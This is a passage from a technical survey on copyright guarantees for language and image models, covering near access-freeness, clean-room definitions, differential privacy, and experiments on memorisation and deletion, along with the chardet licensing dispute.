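Long outputs are a problem even without memorised passages. At 0.228 bits per token, the limit for a whole output passes 160 bits after about 700 tokens, so the bound no longer excludes a 50-token copy somewhere in it. Chen and colleagues estimated k for whole sequences from a GPT-2 model they trained further on medical abstracts, and found that k grew roughly in proportion to length.

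### Later algorithms

*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) addresses the failure of the token-by-token rule with a method called CP-Fuse. It tracks how probable the text so far is under each of the two models, and gives less weight to the model under which the text is more probable. When a passage that only q1 has memorised begins to appear, q2 gets more weight and the text moves away from the original.

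CP-Fuse reduced the reproduction of training text by a factor of more than 25 in tests on models that had trained 50 times on the same 3,000 examples and could recite them at length. A token-by-token version of Vyas and colleagues' rule, using the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities instead of the minimum, tended to follow one model and could reproduce what that model had stored. Chen and colleagues had found that a token-by-token rule reduced memorisation in their test, where the training data repeated 600 examples 40 times. The two results are compatible, since a rule can prevent much copying and still fail when one model is almost certain of every token. CP-Fuse still depends on a clean split of the training data, and it has been proven to balance the two models but not to meet a limit fixed in advance.

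*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids the split by using a single safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. It combines this model with a more capable "risky" model whose training data may include protected works. At each token, the method stays as close as possible to the risky model's distribution while keeping the KL divergence from the safe model's distribution within a budget. Unused budget carries over to later tokens. The method starts with a smaller budget if the risky model predicts some words in the prompt far better than the safe model does, which suggests that the risky model has memorised the source. He and colleagues added this rule because most copying began early in a continuation.

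They tested the method on passages from 16 protected novels, with Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model they trained themselves. They looked for settings that removed at least three quarters of the gap in measured copying between the two models. The best of these scored 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.0 for the safe model alone. In short biographies, 53% of its factual claims were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model. It ran only about 1.1 times slower than Llama alone. This test is much more realistic than the early experiments, but up to a quarter of the excess copying could remain at these settings.

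The formal guarantee is weaker than those results might suggest. The budgets ranged from 0.1 to 20 per token, over outputs of up to 200 tokens. Ordinary prose takes about 3 bits per token, so any budget above 3 is enough to cover a verbatim copy of the entire output. The main theorem also limits only the average log ratio. He and colleagues offer a version that limits the largest ratio, and it produced more fluent but less factual text. They add that NAF doesn't certify that an output is non-infringing, and that its meaning depends on the safe model being free of protected text.

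*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) relaxes the requirement that every model in the comparison be trustworthy. Its algorithm combines several models, assumes that a certain number of them are safe, and lets the rest behave arbitrarily. It can also decline to answer. Declining is sensible when the models barely overlap, which is when Vyas and colleagues' Z approaches zero.

A much simpler method gives a limit that doesn't grow with length. It generates n complete outputs from the safe model, then lets any rule pick one, including a rule that uses the risky model to choose. The system can print a given text only if it is among the n outputs, and the chance of that is at most n times the safe model's probability of producing it. So k is log2 n, or 6 bits for 64 outputs, whatever their length. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) does not claim that the sampling method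 or its bound is new, but treats the bound as a copyright guarantee. In its experiments, picking the best of 64 outputs beat CP-k whenever the two had the same guarantee for the whole output.

The limit is so low because the risky model is only used to choose among 64 texts that the safe model wrote. It can't supply a fact that is missing from all of them, which is a considerable drawback when the safe model gets only 9% of its biographical claims right.

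## How a nearly access-free model can still copy

Near access-freeness (NAF) limits how much more likely a model is to produce an output than a safe model that never trained on the work in question. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), Aloni Cohen (a different Cohen from the lead author of *Data Reconstruction*) constructs models that satisfy this definition and still output their training data word for word. The February 2026 revision also proposes a replacement for NAF that covers the user as well as the model.

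### A lookup table behind the model

The rule from Vyas and colleagues trains one model on each half of the data, takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output, and rescales the results. It works with any training method, so Cohen, following an observation by Thomas Steinke, chose a contrived method that defeats it. This method trains an ordinary model and also stores every training work in a hidden table, indexed by a description of the work's ideas. If a prompt matches an entry, the model returns the work. Otherwise, the ordinary model answers.

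Suppose a 500-word passage C is in the half of the data used to train q1, and no other work has the same ideas. A user types in those ideas, with none of the passage's wording:

1. q1 finds C in its table, so it gives C a probability of 1 and every other output a probability of 0.
2. q2 has no entry for C, so its ordinary model answers. It gives C a tiny probability, say 2^-5000, and spreads the rest over other texts.
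3. The smaller of the two probabilities is 2^-5000 for C and 0 for everything else.
4. These add up to Z = 2^-5000. Dividing by Z gives C a probability of 1.

Cohen's example of such a prompt summarises Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* in one sentence as rhyming advice about life. The combined model could answer with the text of the book.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues. Their rule guarantees a limit of log2(1/Z), which must be calculated separately for each prompt. For this prompt the limit is 5,000 bits, enough to specify the whole passage, so the assumption that k stays small on every prompt fails here. CP-k, the version that rejects outputs above a fixed threshold, would keep generating C and rejecting it forever.

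No developer would build such a table on purpose, but a network that has memorised a passage and recites it when someone describes it behaves in much the same way. There is some evidence that this happens. Cohen discusses VA3, an attack by Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi on image generators protected by a variant of CP-k. In one test, prompting with the caption of a training image, which contained nothing protectable, produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time. Optimised prompts raised this to 8.52%. Generating many images and keeping the one closest to the original raised the two rates to 13.64% and 77.36%. The single-attempt rates are more worrying, because someone who can pick out the closest image must already have the original.

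The theorem for CP-k doesn't directly cover the procedure in VA3, which accepted a fixed share of outputs instead of fixing the threshold. VA3 is therefore not a clean refutation of CP-k, though Cohen still considers it strong evidence of a weakness.

### A few bits at a time

The other construction satisfies NAF with the same small k for every prompt. Vyas and colleagues argued that small leaks matter less for copyright than for privacy. A few bits may reveal a medical diagnosis, but they are unlikely to amount to a copy, since copyright requires a minimum amount of content. This argument is reasonable for a single answer.

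Cohen uses a safe model that answers every prompt with coin tosses, so its answers don't depend on any training data. The leaking model treats the prompt as a position in its training data. With k = 20, it answers with the 20 bits that start at that position. The coin-tossing model would give the same answer with probability 2^-20, so the log ratio is exactly 20 bits and the leaking model satisfies NAF. A user who asks for positions 1, 21, 41 and so on will have a 5,000-bit passage after 250 prompts.

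A smaller k only slows this down. With k = 0.1, the model answers with a single bit that is correct with probability 0.536 instead of 0.5. The user asks for the same bit many times and takes the majority answer. About 5,100 repetitions per bit, or about 25 million queries in total, are enough to get the entire passage right with 99% probability.

Coin tosses are an unusual safe model, but Cohen notes that the same trick can work with a fluent one. The leaking model would write normal sentences but be slightly more likely to produce those whose hash encodes the next bit of the training data. Each answer would look harmless, like the two files in the secret-sharing trick that defeats derivation similarity.

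This construction spreads a copy over several outputs, whereas the NAF bound covers one answer at a time. If each answer has a limit of k bits, m prompts allow up to mk bits. Picking the best of 64 outputs from a safe model has a limit of 6 bits per prompt, which adds up in the same way. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* calculates that this method's guarantee lasts for 38 queries for a typical protected passage of 50 tokens, which takes about 230 bits. That is the worst case, in which the program that picks the outputs colludes with the user, and the 38 queries have to cover everyone who might pool their answers. The paper concedes that few public services would accept such a cap.

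### Tainted training

In both constructions the user contributes none of the work's wording. Cohen calls a training algorithm *tainted* if one fixed procedure for using its models can copy from any training dataset. When given only the ideas of any work in the dataset, the procedure must have a better than 99% chance of outputting something substantially similar to a work in that dataset.

The procedure has to be fixed before anyone chooses the data, so it can't contain the works, and any copying must come through the model. The procedure is to type in the ideas for the lookup table, and to read out the positions in order for the leaking model.

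By contrast, an algorithm that returns the same model whatever it trains on can't be tainted. Two works can express the same ideas so differently that no text is similar to both. The user receives the same ideas and the same model whichever work the algorithm trains on, so there is at least one of the two works that the output matches at most half the time.

Any definition of copyright protection must at least exclude tainted algorithms, and NAF does not. But a definition that excluded them could still allow copying. An algorithm that built the lookup table 90% of the time, and otherwise returned one fixed model whatever the data, would not be tainted, because no procedure could then succeed more than 99% of the time on every dataset.

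### Putting the user in the definition

NAF compares two models' answers to one prompt. Cohen instead compares what a user produces. Cohen defines a user as any procedure that starts with some side information, queries the model any number of times, and outputs a finished work. The side information can include protected works, since someone writing a children's book may well own a copy of *Green Eggs and Ham*.

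The comparison is based on the clean room used in reverse engineering, where engineers receive a product's specifications but never see the product, so any resemblance must be independent. For a protected work c, the clean room contains the same user and a model trained in the same way, but on data that excludes c and anything derived from c in a way that matters for copyright.

The definition then has two parts:

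- A user is *β-blameless* if, for every protected work c, the probability that their clean-room output is substantially similar to c, or to any protected work that the training data gave no access to, is at most β.
- A training algorithm is *(κ, β)-clean* if every β-blameless user who works with the real model has a probability of at most κ of producing something substantially similar to any protected work.

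Someone who pastes a passage into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it would get the passage in the clean room too. That user is not blameless, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Someone who types only the passage's ideas into the lookup-table model is certain to get the passage, but would have a 2^-5000 chance of getting it in the clean room, where the table has no entry for it. The training algorithm is therefore not clean. The leaking model also fails, because the definition applies to the text the user has assembled after 250 prompts rather than to each 20-bit answer.

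Cohen proves more generally that no tainted algorithm can be clean, as long as people can express the same ideas in enough dissimilar ways.

For any one work, the logarithm of the ratio of the real probability to the clean-room probability is again the number of bits that access contributed. Unlike NAF, this measure covers the user's entire session.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Cohen shows that differentially private training can meet this definition. Training is differentially private if adding or removing any one item changes the probability of every possible result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's influence on the weights and adding random noise. The guarantee also covers anything later done with the model, including any number of queries. If ε = 5 and δ is zero, the factor is 148, so access to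 one item contributes at most 7.2 bits in total, whereas NAF allows up to k bits for each prompt.

The theorem requires the training data to be what Cohen calls *golden*, meaning that at most one item stems from any protected work. Large web datasets rarely meet this condition. If several items stem from the same work, building the clean room means removing all of them, and a guarantee about one item no longer covers the change.

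Let N be the number of protected works that the data give access to. The probability of copying any work outside the data is at most β, because a blameless user's clean room is the same as the real world for those works. For each of the N works in the data, differential privacy raises the clean-room probability to at most e^ε × β + δ. Adding these up gives the bound:

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

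Cohen illustrates it with ε = 5 and 200,000 works. Stephen King, writing his next bestseller, will accept a risk of only one in a billion, while an ordinary person writing a wedding toast will accept one in ten. Since e^5 × 200,000 is about 29.7 million, β has to be about 29.7 million times smaller than the acceptable risk, even if δ is zero. The values of β printed in the paper are larger than that:

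| User | Acceptable risk κ | β printed in the paper | β the theorem requires | Bound at the printed β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen King | 10^-9 | 10^-15 | 3.4 × 10^-17 | 3 × 10^-8 |
| Wedding toast | 0.1 | 10^-6 | 3.4 × 10^-9 | 30, which is no limit at all |

The printed values are too large by factors of about 30 and 300. The theorem's proof is sound, but the error in the example makes the result look more practical than it is. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of around 10^-6 or 10^-9. At 10^-9, the bound for 200,000 works is about 3%, which is good enough for the toast. At 10^-6, the bound is good enough only if the data give access to no more than about 670 protected works. King can't reach one in a billion with either value, because κ is always larger than β. Cohen advises King to write without the model.

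The allowance δ also matters because each work adds its own δ to the bound. With 200,000 works, a typical δ of 10^-5 would add 2 to the bound and make it meaningless. For the toast, δ must be below 5 × 10^-7 even before counting β.

Cohen says the growth with N makes the theorem mostly of theoretical interest, but expects to improve it. Summing the risk over every work is pessimistic, because a photorealistic bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. If only 200 works had anything in common with the toast, a β of 3.4 × 10^-6 would be enough. That seems plausible, though nobody has proved a version of the theorem that counts only the relevant works.

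Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits to having no good explanation for why people could avoid being influenced by works they know, except that they seem to do it every day. The paper's practical proposal therefore doesn't depend on whether the user is blameless. If a user's output infringes a work that appears too often in the training data, the provider pays. Experts for each side can settle whether the work appears too often by searching the data, without reconstructing what the user typed or which other tools the user had.

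### Would it help in court?

Vyas and colleagues modelled NAF on the legal elements of access and substantial similarity. A defendant could use it to show that an output is close to what a model without access would have produced. *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (2024) notes that they left open whether this would be a valid defence.

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, argue that it would not, because someone who copied a work from the plaintiff can't escape liability by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. They build on the judge Learned Hand's remark that a person who had never come across Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" but somehow composed it anew would own a copyright in the new poem. Others could not copy that poem, although they could still copy Keats's. Lee and colleagues call the second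 poet Shmeats.

Suppose a model trains on both odes. The safe model for Shmeats's ode has still trained on Keats's, so it may be just as likely to print the same words, and k can be zero. Yet if the real model learned the words from Shmeats's page, it has copied Shmeats. NAF measures whether access changed the probability of the output, but legal copying depends on where the output came from, and the two can differ when either source alone would have been enough to produce it.

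A defendant who really had no access is in a much better position than a NAF defendant, who can only describe how the output might have come about. In *Selle v. Gibb*, the Bee Gees introduced a tape of themselves composing "How Deep Is Your Love". Lee and colleagues think a developer whose training data contain neither the work nor anything derived from it has a similarly strong argument, though it may be hard to prove.

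Cohen agrees that the defence fails. The defendant had access to the work through the model, and if the similarity is striking enough, the plaintiff may not even need to prove access separately. On this view, NAF is valuable because it makes similar outputs unlikely. Clean-room protection is valuable for the same reason, and it doesn't excuse a copy of Shmeats's ode either. A user who asks for Keats's ode would get Shmeats's words in the clean room too, so under the definition that user counts as blameworthy and loses the guarantee, even if they only wanted to read Keats.

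*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) objects more broadly that NAF and differential privacy both limit the influence of individual works, whereas copyright law allows a great deal of influence and often encourages it. The rap group 2 Live Crew took significant portions of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody, and the Supreme Court accepted that such a parody can be fair use. A model that has to stay close to one that was not trained on the song could hardly produce the parody.

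Letting the song's safe model train on the song, so that it can learn to write parodies, doesn't solve the problem, because NAF requires the final model to stay close to every protected work's safe model. Suppose the safe model for an unrelated novel wasn't trained on the song and needs 300 bits to encode the parody. With k = 20, the final model can output the parody with a probability of at most 2^-280, even though the parody takes nothing from the novel.

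Elkin-Koren and colleagues also find these methods too lenient, because a model can learn protected expression from another work that contains it. A model trained on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince might infringe the Lynn Goldsmith photograph they were based on, even if it never trained on the photograph.

Cohen accepts both points but calls the idea of reducing copyright to privacy a straw man. The aim is to find conditions sufficient to prevent infringement. A condition that is too strict can be improved, but one that is too lenient doesn't prevent infringement. The clean room is meant to fix the leniency by removing everything that stems from the photograph, including Warhol's portraits. This works if somebody can identify all of it.

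Differential privacy is still strict because it limits the influence of every item, so a public-domain poem or a useful fact that appears only once is treated the same as a protected novel. Elkin-Koren and colleagues suggest a more modest use of NAF that avoids this, in which a high ratio flags an output for closer examination rather than blocking it.

### Access and similarity as games

In *The Access–Similarity Lens*, Saha, Huang and colleagues (2026) return to the question of what the weights contain. They turn access and similarity into two games between a plaintiff and a defendant.

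In the access game, the defendant tosses a coin to decide whether to train on the full data or on the data without any item that shares protected expression with the work. The plaintiff gets the work, the remaining data and the model, and has to say which dataset the model was trained on. This is a form of membership inference. The defendant's guarantee has two numbers, a limit on false accusations and a limit on correct ones. For example, the defendant might guarantee that any test that wrongly accuses at most 1% of models trained without the work will correctly identify at most 5% of those trained with it.

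In the similarity game, the plaintiff tries to reconstruct the work from the model, to within a set distance, without being given the work. The plaintiff knows only how likely each candidate is (for example, each abstract that could go with a certain title). The guarantee limits the probability of success. The list of candidates acts as the background. If it contains only one text, the plaintiff can name that text without using the model.

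A plaintiff can disprove either guarantee by beating its stated limit. Clean-room protection lacks this advantage because nobody can check β. A failed attack proves much less, since a better one may exist. Winning the access game shows only that the weights hold some information about the work, because membership inference can succeed where extraction fails. The similarity game is much closer to a test for a stored copy.

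Saha and colleagues prove that differential privacy limits success in both games. Their theorem allows the data to contain several related items if the privacy guarantee covers removing all of them at once, which generally requires more noise. They also extend Cohen's leaking model to show that, for any k above zero, some models satisfy NAF but lose both games almost every time.

Their experiments used small datasets of 1,000 training examples each. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on abstracts of mathematics papers and on short stories, and the image generator Stable Diffusion on Pokémon pictures and on photographs from the web collection LAION. The table gives the share of training examples that the membership test identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of the examples outside the training set. Random guessing would identify 1%.

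| Training data | No protection | CP-k, accepting 25% of outputs | Differential privacy, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics abstracts | 85.2% | 82.7% | 1.3% |
| Stories | 83.0% | 68.3% | 1.0% |
| Pokémon pictures | 70.5% | 79.1% | 1.2% |
| LAION photographs | 4.0% | 11.2% | 0.8% |

For the similarity game, Saha and colleagues generated ten outputs from each training example's prompt, chose the one that looked most like memorised material, and compared it with the original. Differential privacy made reconstruction much less successful, while CP-k made little difference. They conclude that NAF doesn't provide meaningful protection against either accusation.

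That conclusion about access is unsurprising, since CP-k filters outputs and leaves the weights unchanged. The reconstruction results are more damaging because they concern outputs. However, Saha and colleagues fixed the share of outputs that CP-k accepts, as VA3 did. If a model recites its training data on most attempts, a rule that must accept a quarter of them may have to let recitations through, whereas a strict threshold would have blocked them all.

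The comparison also favours differential privacy because the private models trained for fewer passes over the data. The private language models trained for 10 passes and the others for 25, while the private image models trained for 25 and the others for 50. Fewer passes usually mean less memorisation, so part of the difference may come from the shorter training rather than the noise.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee the low scores in the table. With ε = 5 and 1% false accusations, it limits correct ones to 148%, which has no effect because the rate can't exceed 100% anyway. At 0.1% false accusations, the limit would be about 15%. With ε = 50, the theorem gives no useful limit at any realistic rate of false accusations, yet the test still identified only 2.0% of the mathematics abstracts. Either noisy training protects far better than anyone has proved, or these attacks are too weak to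 detect what the model still retains.

Private training lowered an automatic judge's fluency scores only slightly, from 3.86 to 3.58 for stories and from 3.07 to 3.01 for abstracts. The overall loss of quality may be larger, because an abstract can be fluent without being specific, and Saha and colleagues suspect that private training removes some of the specific detail.

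## When removing a work from the data does not remove access

Comparing a model trained with a work to one trained without it makes sense only if the training data divide cleanly into the work, x, and everything else, R. Deleting x gives a fair baseline if R helps a model with x no more than general background does:

K(x|R) ≈ K(x|background)

It is reasonable to assume that removing a passage of a novel from the data removes access to it if the passage occurs only once. A model can learn English and perhaps something about the author from the remaining data, R, but the exact wording of the passage, x, still takes nearly as many bits to specify given R as without it. If R contains a second copy, K(x|R) falls to the few dozen bits needed to locate that copy. A model trained on R then has almost the same access to x as a model trained on everything, so the difference between the two models is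 close to zero whatever they have stored.

### A poem with thousands of copies

Suppose that 5,000 web pages quote a poem in full, and a model trained on all of them can recite it. If the developer deletes any one page and trains again, 4,999 copies remain and the new model recites the poem just as well. Removing any single page makes no difference, even though the model learned the poem only from these pages.

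Philosophers call this overdetermination. If two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, removing just one fire would not have saved the house. Testing by removing one cause at a time therefore fails to identify either fire as a cause.

Zhang and colleagues measured counterfactual memorisation by training many models on random subsets of the data, which reduces the problem when there are only a few copies. Suppose a model can recite a passage whenever it has trained on at least one of m copies, and each model trains on a random quarter of the data. A given copy makes a difference only if the model has none of the others, so its score is 0.75^(m−1). That is 0.75 for two copies, 0.075 for ten, and less than one in a million for fifty. Zhang and colleagues describe their measure as picking out rare information that no other example conveys, whereas the text of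 a famous poem appears in many examples.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, observed this effect in a small language model. When a text had near-duplicates in the training data, including the text itself had much less influence on the model's predictions of it, yet the model could still nearly reproduce it. They recommend measuring how every training example influences every other. This method exposed near-duplicate pictures in the image collection CIFAR-10, and it should work well when a text has one or two close copies. It would do little for the poem, because each of the 5,000 copies has equally little influence, and the model's dependence on them would show only if they were all deleted together.

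Deleting every page that contains the poem would also remove much of the criticism, biography and lesson plans that appear alongside it. If the developer cuts out only the poem, essays that quote it two lines at a time may together still contain all of it. If the developer deletes the essays as well, the second model will know less about the poet and the period. This hardly affects a test of recitation, because commentary without quotations would save few of the bits needed to encode the poem's wording. But it could account for most of the difference between the models in a test of whether they can explain the poem, and the developer would then attribute to the poem what the first model had learned from critics.

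### Completing texts after their removal

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tried deletion on a large scale in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 documents. They deleted those 50-token sequences wherever they occurred in the data, trained a new model from scratch, and repeated the test.

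When Liu and colleagues deleted only exact matches from the training data, models trained on the rest could still complete up to about 40% of the deleted sequences. The researchers searched the remaining data for the sources of a random sample of these completions and found near-duplicates for every one. One sequence that a model could still complete came from a genealogy site's page about the surname Mienert-barth. The model completed it correctly, including the site's misspelling "knowldge", presumably because the site uses the same template for other surnames. The model had stored the template and took the name from the prompt.

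A stricter filter deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of five tokens with one of the sequences. A model trained on the remaining data completed only about 1% of the sequences, and most of those followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. But to remove about 7.6 million tokens of memorised text, the filter deleted roughly 10.4 billion tokens, or 31% of the training data. Nearly all of the deleted text must have been ordinary writing that happened to share a common phrase with a sequence. The new model is a poor baseline because it lost so much other data.

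| Shortest shared run that triggers deletion | Share of training data kept |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 99.95% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% |
| 5 tokens | 69% |

The 40% figure doesn't apply to novels. The sequences were the openings of web pages, which contain a lot of boilerplate, and Liu and colleagues chose them because the first model could complete them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on OLMo-2-1B, another open model, and found that many of the memorised sequences were software licences and similar standard text. Such text nearly always has close variants elsewhere. A page of a little-known novel may have none, in which case deleting it should remove the model's access to it.

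### Near copies

Deduplication tools commonly remove repeated runs of at least 50 tokens. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested how much a model learns from copies that differ too much for these tools to remove. They used copyright traps, which are artificial sequences that an author hides in a text to find out later whether a model trained on it. They put a different 100-token trap into each of 100 public-domain books, ten times per book, and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books. They left the first copy of each trap unchanged and replaced some of the tokens in the other nine.

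They measured memorisation by how well a membership test could tell the traps from similar sequences that the model hadn't seen. The score is the probability that the test ranks a random trap above a random unseen sequence, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Copies in each book | Score |
|---|---|
| One | 0.59 |
| Ten, with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| Ten, with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten identical | 0.90 |

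Copies with four changed tokens therefore gave about 90% of the benefit of exact ones. Almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in The Pile, a widely used training collection, had at least one further copy that differed by four tokens or fewer. A developer who deletes every exact copy of a passage may leave most of the model's access to it in place, although the scores measure detection rather than whether the model can recite the passage.

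Liu and colleagues showed that a model can also learn to recite a text from variants alone. They took texts of about 250 tokens that were too recent for the models to have seen, and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one test, they replaced about half of the text with random tokens, at different positions in each version. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced the original word for word.

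Counting tokens across the versions recovers almost all of the text. At any position, the true token appears in about half of the versions, while a random token almost never appears twice. With ten versions, the true token appears at least twice at about 99% of positions. K(x|version) is therefore large for any single version, but the complexity of x given all the versions together is close to zero. An exact search for the text would find none of the versions.

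Nobody would write such a dataset by accident, and Liu and colleagues failed to produce the effect with naturally occurring text. Cutting the text into short chunks also worked badly, and most models failed with chunks of 25 tokens. But badly scanned editions and careless transcripts of one book are a milder version of such a dataset, and large web collections may contain many of them.

### Paraphrases, translations and text from other models

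A model can also learn about a work from text that shares none of its sentences. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used one language model to paraphrase a set of artificial biographies in several ways, then trained other models on the paraphrases. The trained models could supply a biography's personal details when given the rest of it. When given only a name, the larger of them did better than a model trained on many exact copies.

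A good paraphrase carries over mostly facts and gives little help with the original's wording. A translation keeps much more, including the order of events, the images and the dialogue, so a model that translated it back might come quite close to the original sentences. Deleting the English edition of a novel from the data while leaving the French one removes the exact words but much less of the expression.

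A dispute that began in March 2026 involved several of these routes. According to Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy*, Mark Pilgrim created chardet, which guesses a file's character encoding, in 2006 by porting a Mozilla library to Python. He released it under the LGPL, which requires modified versions to stay under the same terms. Dan Blanchard, the main maintainer since 2013, had long wanted a more permissive licence so that chardet could join Python's standard library. He used Anthropic's Claude to write version 7.0.0 and released it under the permissive MIT licence.

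Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to do this. LWN reports his argument that it didn't matter whether they called it a complete rewrite, because they had "ample exposure" to the old code and were not working in a clean room. Pilgrim is plainly right about the exposure, since Blanchard had maintained the old code for over a decade. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard also acknowledges that Claude already had knowledge of chardet, and he goes through the transcripts to find every time it touched the old code.

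The evidence on similarity, however, suggests that little was copied. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* reports that the plagiarism detector JPlag found an average similarity of 0.04% between the old code and the new. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted, Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had identified protected expression that survived into the new version. The two versions do share a public interface, the set of commands that other programs call. But Haviv and colleagues note that widely adopted interfaces can lose protection when they serve a function, so a court might well discount this similarity. Fontana's position is better supported so far, although JPlag looks for matching stretches of code and could miss copied organisation at a higher level.

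It would be hard to settle the matter by comparing models trained with and without chardet. Anthropic could in principle retrain Claude without it, but the new model might still learn the same design from Mozilla's library or from other projects that include chardet's code. If the new model wrote a similar program, that could be because Pilgrim's contribution didn't matter or because some of it was still in the data. Blanchard's own memory would also be the same whichever model he used.

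A clean room is more plausible when the copied product is closed-source. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes ArtCraft, a suite whose developer, Brandon Thomas, reportedly used Claude to recreate seven Adobe applications from public specifications and observation. Adobe doesn't publish the source code, so Claude is much less likely to have trained on it. Guadamuz cautions that nobody outside the project yet knows how it produced the code.

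Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that Asahi Linux, which lets people run Linux on Apple computers, is moving its code to a stricter licence after finding what it regards as AI-assisted licence laundering. The change will help only if courts treat AI-assisted rewrites as derived from the original, since a licence doesn't bind an independent work.

### A graph of what stems from what

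Cohen uses a *copyright dependency graph* to define what a clean room must leave out. Each work is a point, with arrows to itself and to every work that derives from it in a way that matters for copyright. Scrubbing a work c from a dataset means deleting every item that has an arrow from c, including c itself. Cohen assumes that what remains gives no legal access to c.

If the poem is still in copyright, scrubbing deletes all 5,000 copies at once, which solves the overdetermination problem. It also deletes translations and close adaptations, whatever words they use. Scrubbing follows only direct arrows, so scrubbing an English novel deletes a parody of its French translation only if there is also an arrow from the novel to the parody.

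The hard part of applying the definition is deciding where to draw the arrows. Whoever draws the graph has to decide whether an essay that quotes four lines stems from the poem, or whether chardet 7.0.0 stems from chardet 6. There is an arrow between those versions if Pilgrim is right, and probably not if Fontana is. The graph can't settle that legal dispute because drawing it requires already having an answer.

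Cohen expects the model's developer or a company that sells training data to do this work. To build the golden dataset that the theorem on differential privacy requires, they have to recognise two adaptations of a film as related even if the film itself isn't in the data. Cohen thinks this is feasible but expensive for tens of thousands of items, and hopeless for pre-training a large model. A dataset of 50,000 items has about 1.25 billion pairs to check, and one with a billion documents has about 5 × 10^17.

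A developer could get a small dataset more cheaply by commissioning new works with known origins, or by buying data from a supplier who records the dependencies and pays if the records are wrong. The dataset should also stay golden over time, because expiring copyrights only remove restrictions and no item already in the data can derive from a work written later.

However, the graph is the wrong guide to which texts to delete when looking for stored copies. It does not cover works whose copyright has expired, so a model trained in the clean room may recite an old poem perfectly. Summaries, facts and ideas also stay in the data, as they should in a clean room, but the model may have learned a particular name or number from them.

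### Outputs that depend on a single work

In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) propose using the with-and-without comparison as a legal test, under which an AI output infringes on a work if the system could not have produced that output without the work in its training data. The test would cover a convincing imitation of Cormac McCarthy's style even if it shared no sentence with his novels, which goes well beyond current law. They intend it to supplement existing tests.

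In their model, each creation is a point in d-dimensional space. A generator g turns a collection of works, C, into the set g(C) of everything it could produce from them. This set includes every work in C, adding works to C never removes outputs, and running g on its own outputs gives nothing new. An output is a *violation* of work c if it is in g(C) but not in g(C without c). It is *permissible* if g could still produce it no matter which single work is removed from C.

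The simplest example is a generator that blends existing works. If the works are points on a line, it can produce every point between the lowest and the highest. With works at 0, 2, 5 and 9, it covers the range from 0 to 9. Without the work at 9, it covers only 0 to 5, and without the work at 0, it covers only 2 to 9. The permissible outputs are therefore those from 2 to 5, a third of the full range.

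An exact copy of the work at 5 is permissible in this example, because the generator could also have reached 5 by blending the works at 2 and 9. Liang and Lu accept that an output may closely resemble a work and still be permissible. This is sensible if the space represents broad stylistic features, but not if it represents the wording of a page, because no mixture of other novels would yield the same 500 words.

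Near copies cause a further problem. An output at 8 is a violation of the work at 9. If someone publishes it anyway and it enters the training data, the permissible range expands to 2 through 8, and the same output becomes permissible. Liang and Lu prove that adding a former violation to the collection always enlarges the permissible set. Under their basic rule, copying a work often enough would therefore make further copying lawful. They also offer a version that removes groups of works together, which prevents this if the group contains both 8 and 9. But to group them, somebody has to know that 8 came from 9, which is the information in Cohen's graph.

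Applying the test to a language model also requires deciding what "could have generated" means. A language model gives every text some probability above zero, so strictly speaking it can generate any text, even if a particular work is removed from its training data. Suppose a passage has a probability of 2^-150 when the novel is left out of the training data and 2^-5 when it is included. The passage counts as a violation if the cut-off for "can generate" is 2^-10, but not if it is 2^-160. The 145-bit difference between the two probabilities is more informative than the yes-or-no answer.

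#### Light and heavy tails

Liang and Lu's main theorem assumes that new works are independent random draws from one distribution, that the generator can blend works, and that small changes in the works have small effects. If the distribution's tails are light, meaning roughly that extreme works become rare fast enough, the permissible share of the outputs approaches 100% as works accumulate. This is because, with enough similar works, the generator can produce any given output without relying on one particular work. If the tails are heavy, a new work can still be far more extreme than all the others, and the permissible share need not approach 100%.

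Suppose the positions of the works in the blending generator follow an exponential distribution, which has light tails. The highest of n works is then at about ln n + 0.58 and exceeds the second highest by 1 on average. Violations make up about 13% of the range for 1,000 works and 7% for a million, so their share falls slowly towards zero. For a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, which has heavy tails, on average one third of the range depends on the highest work, however many works there are.

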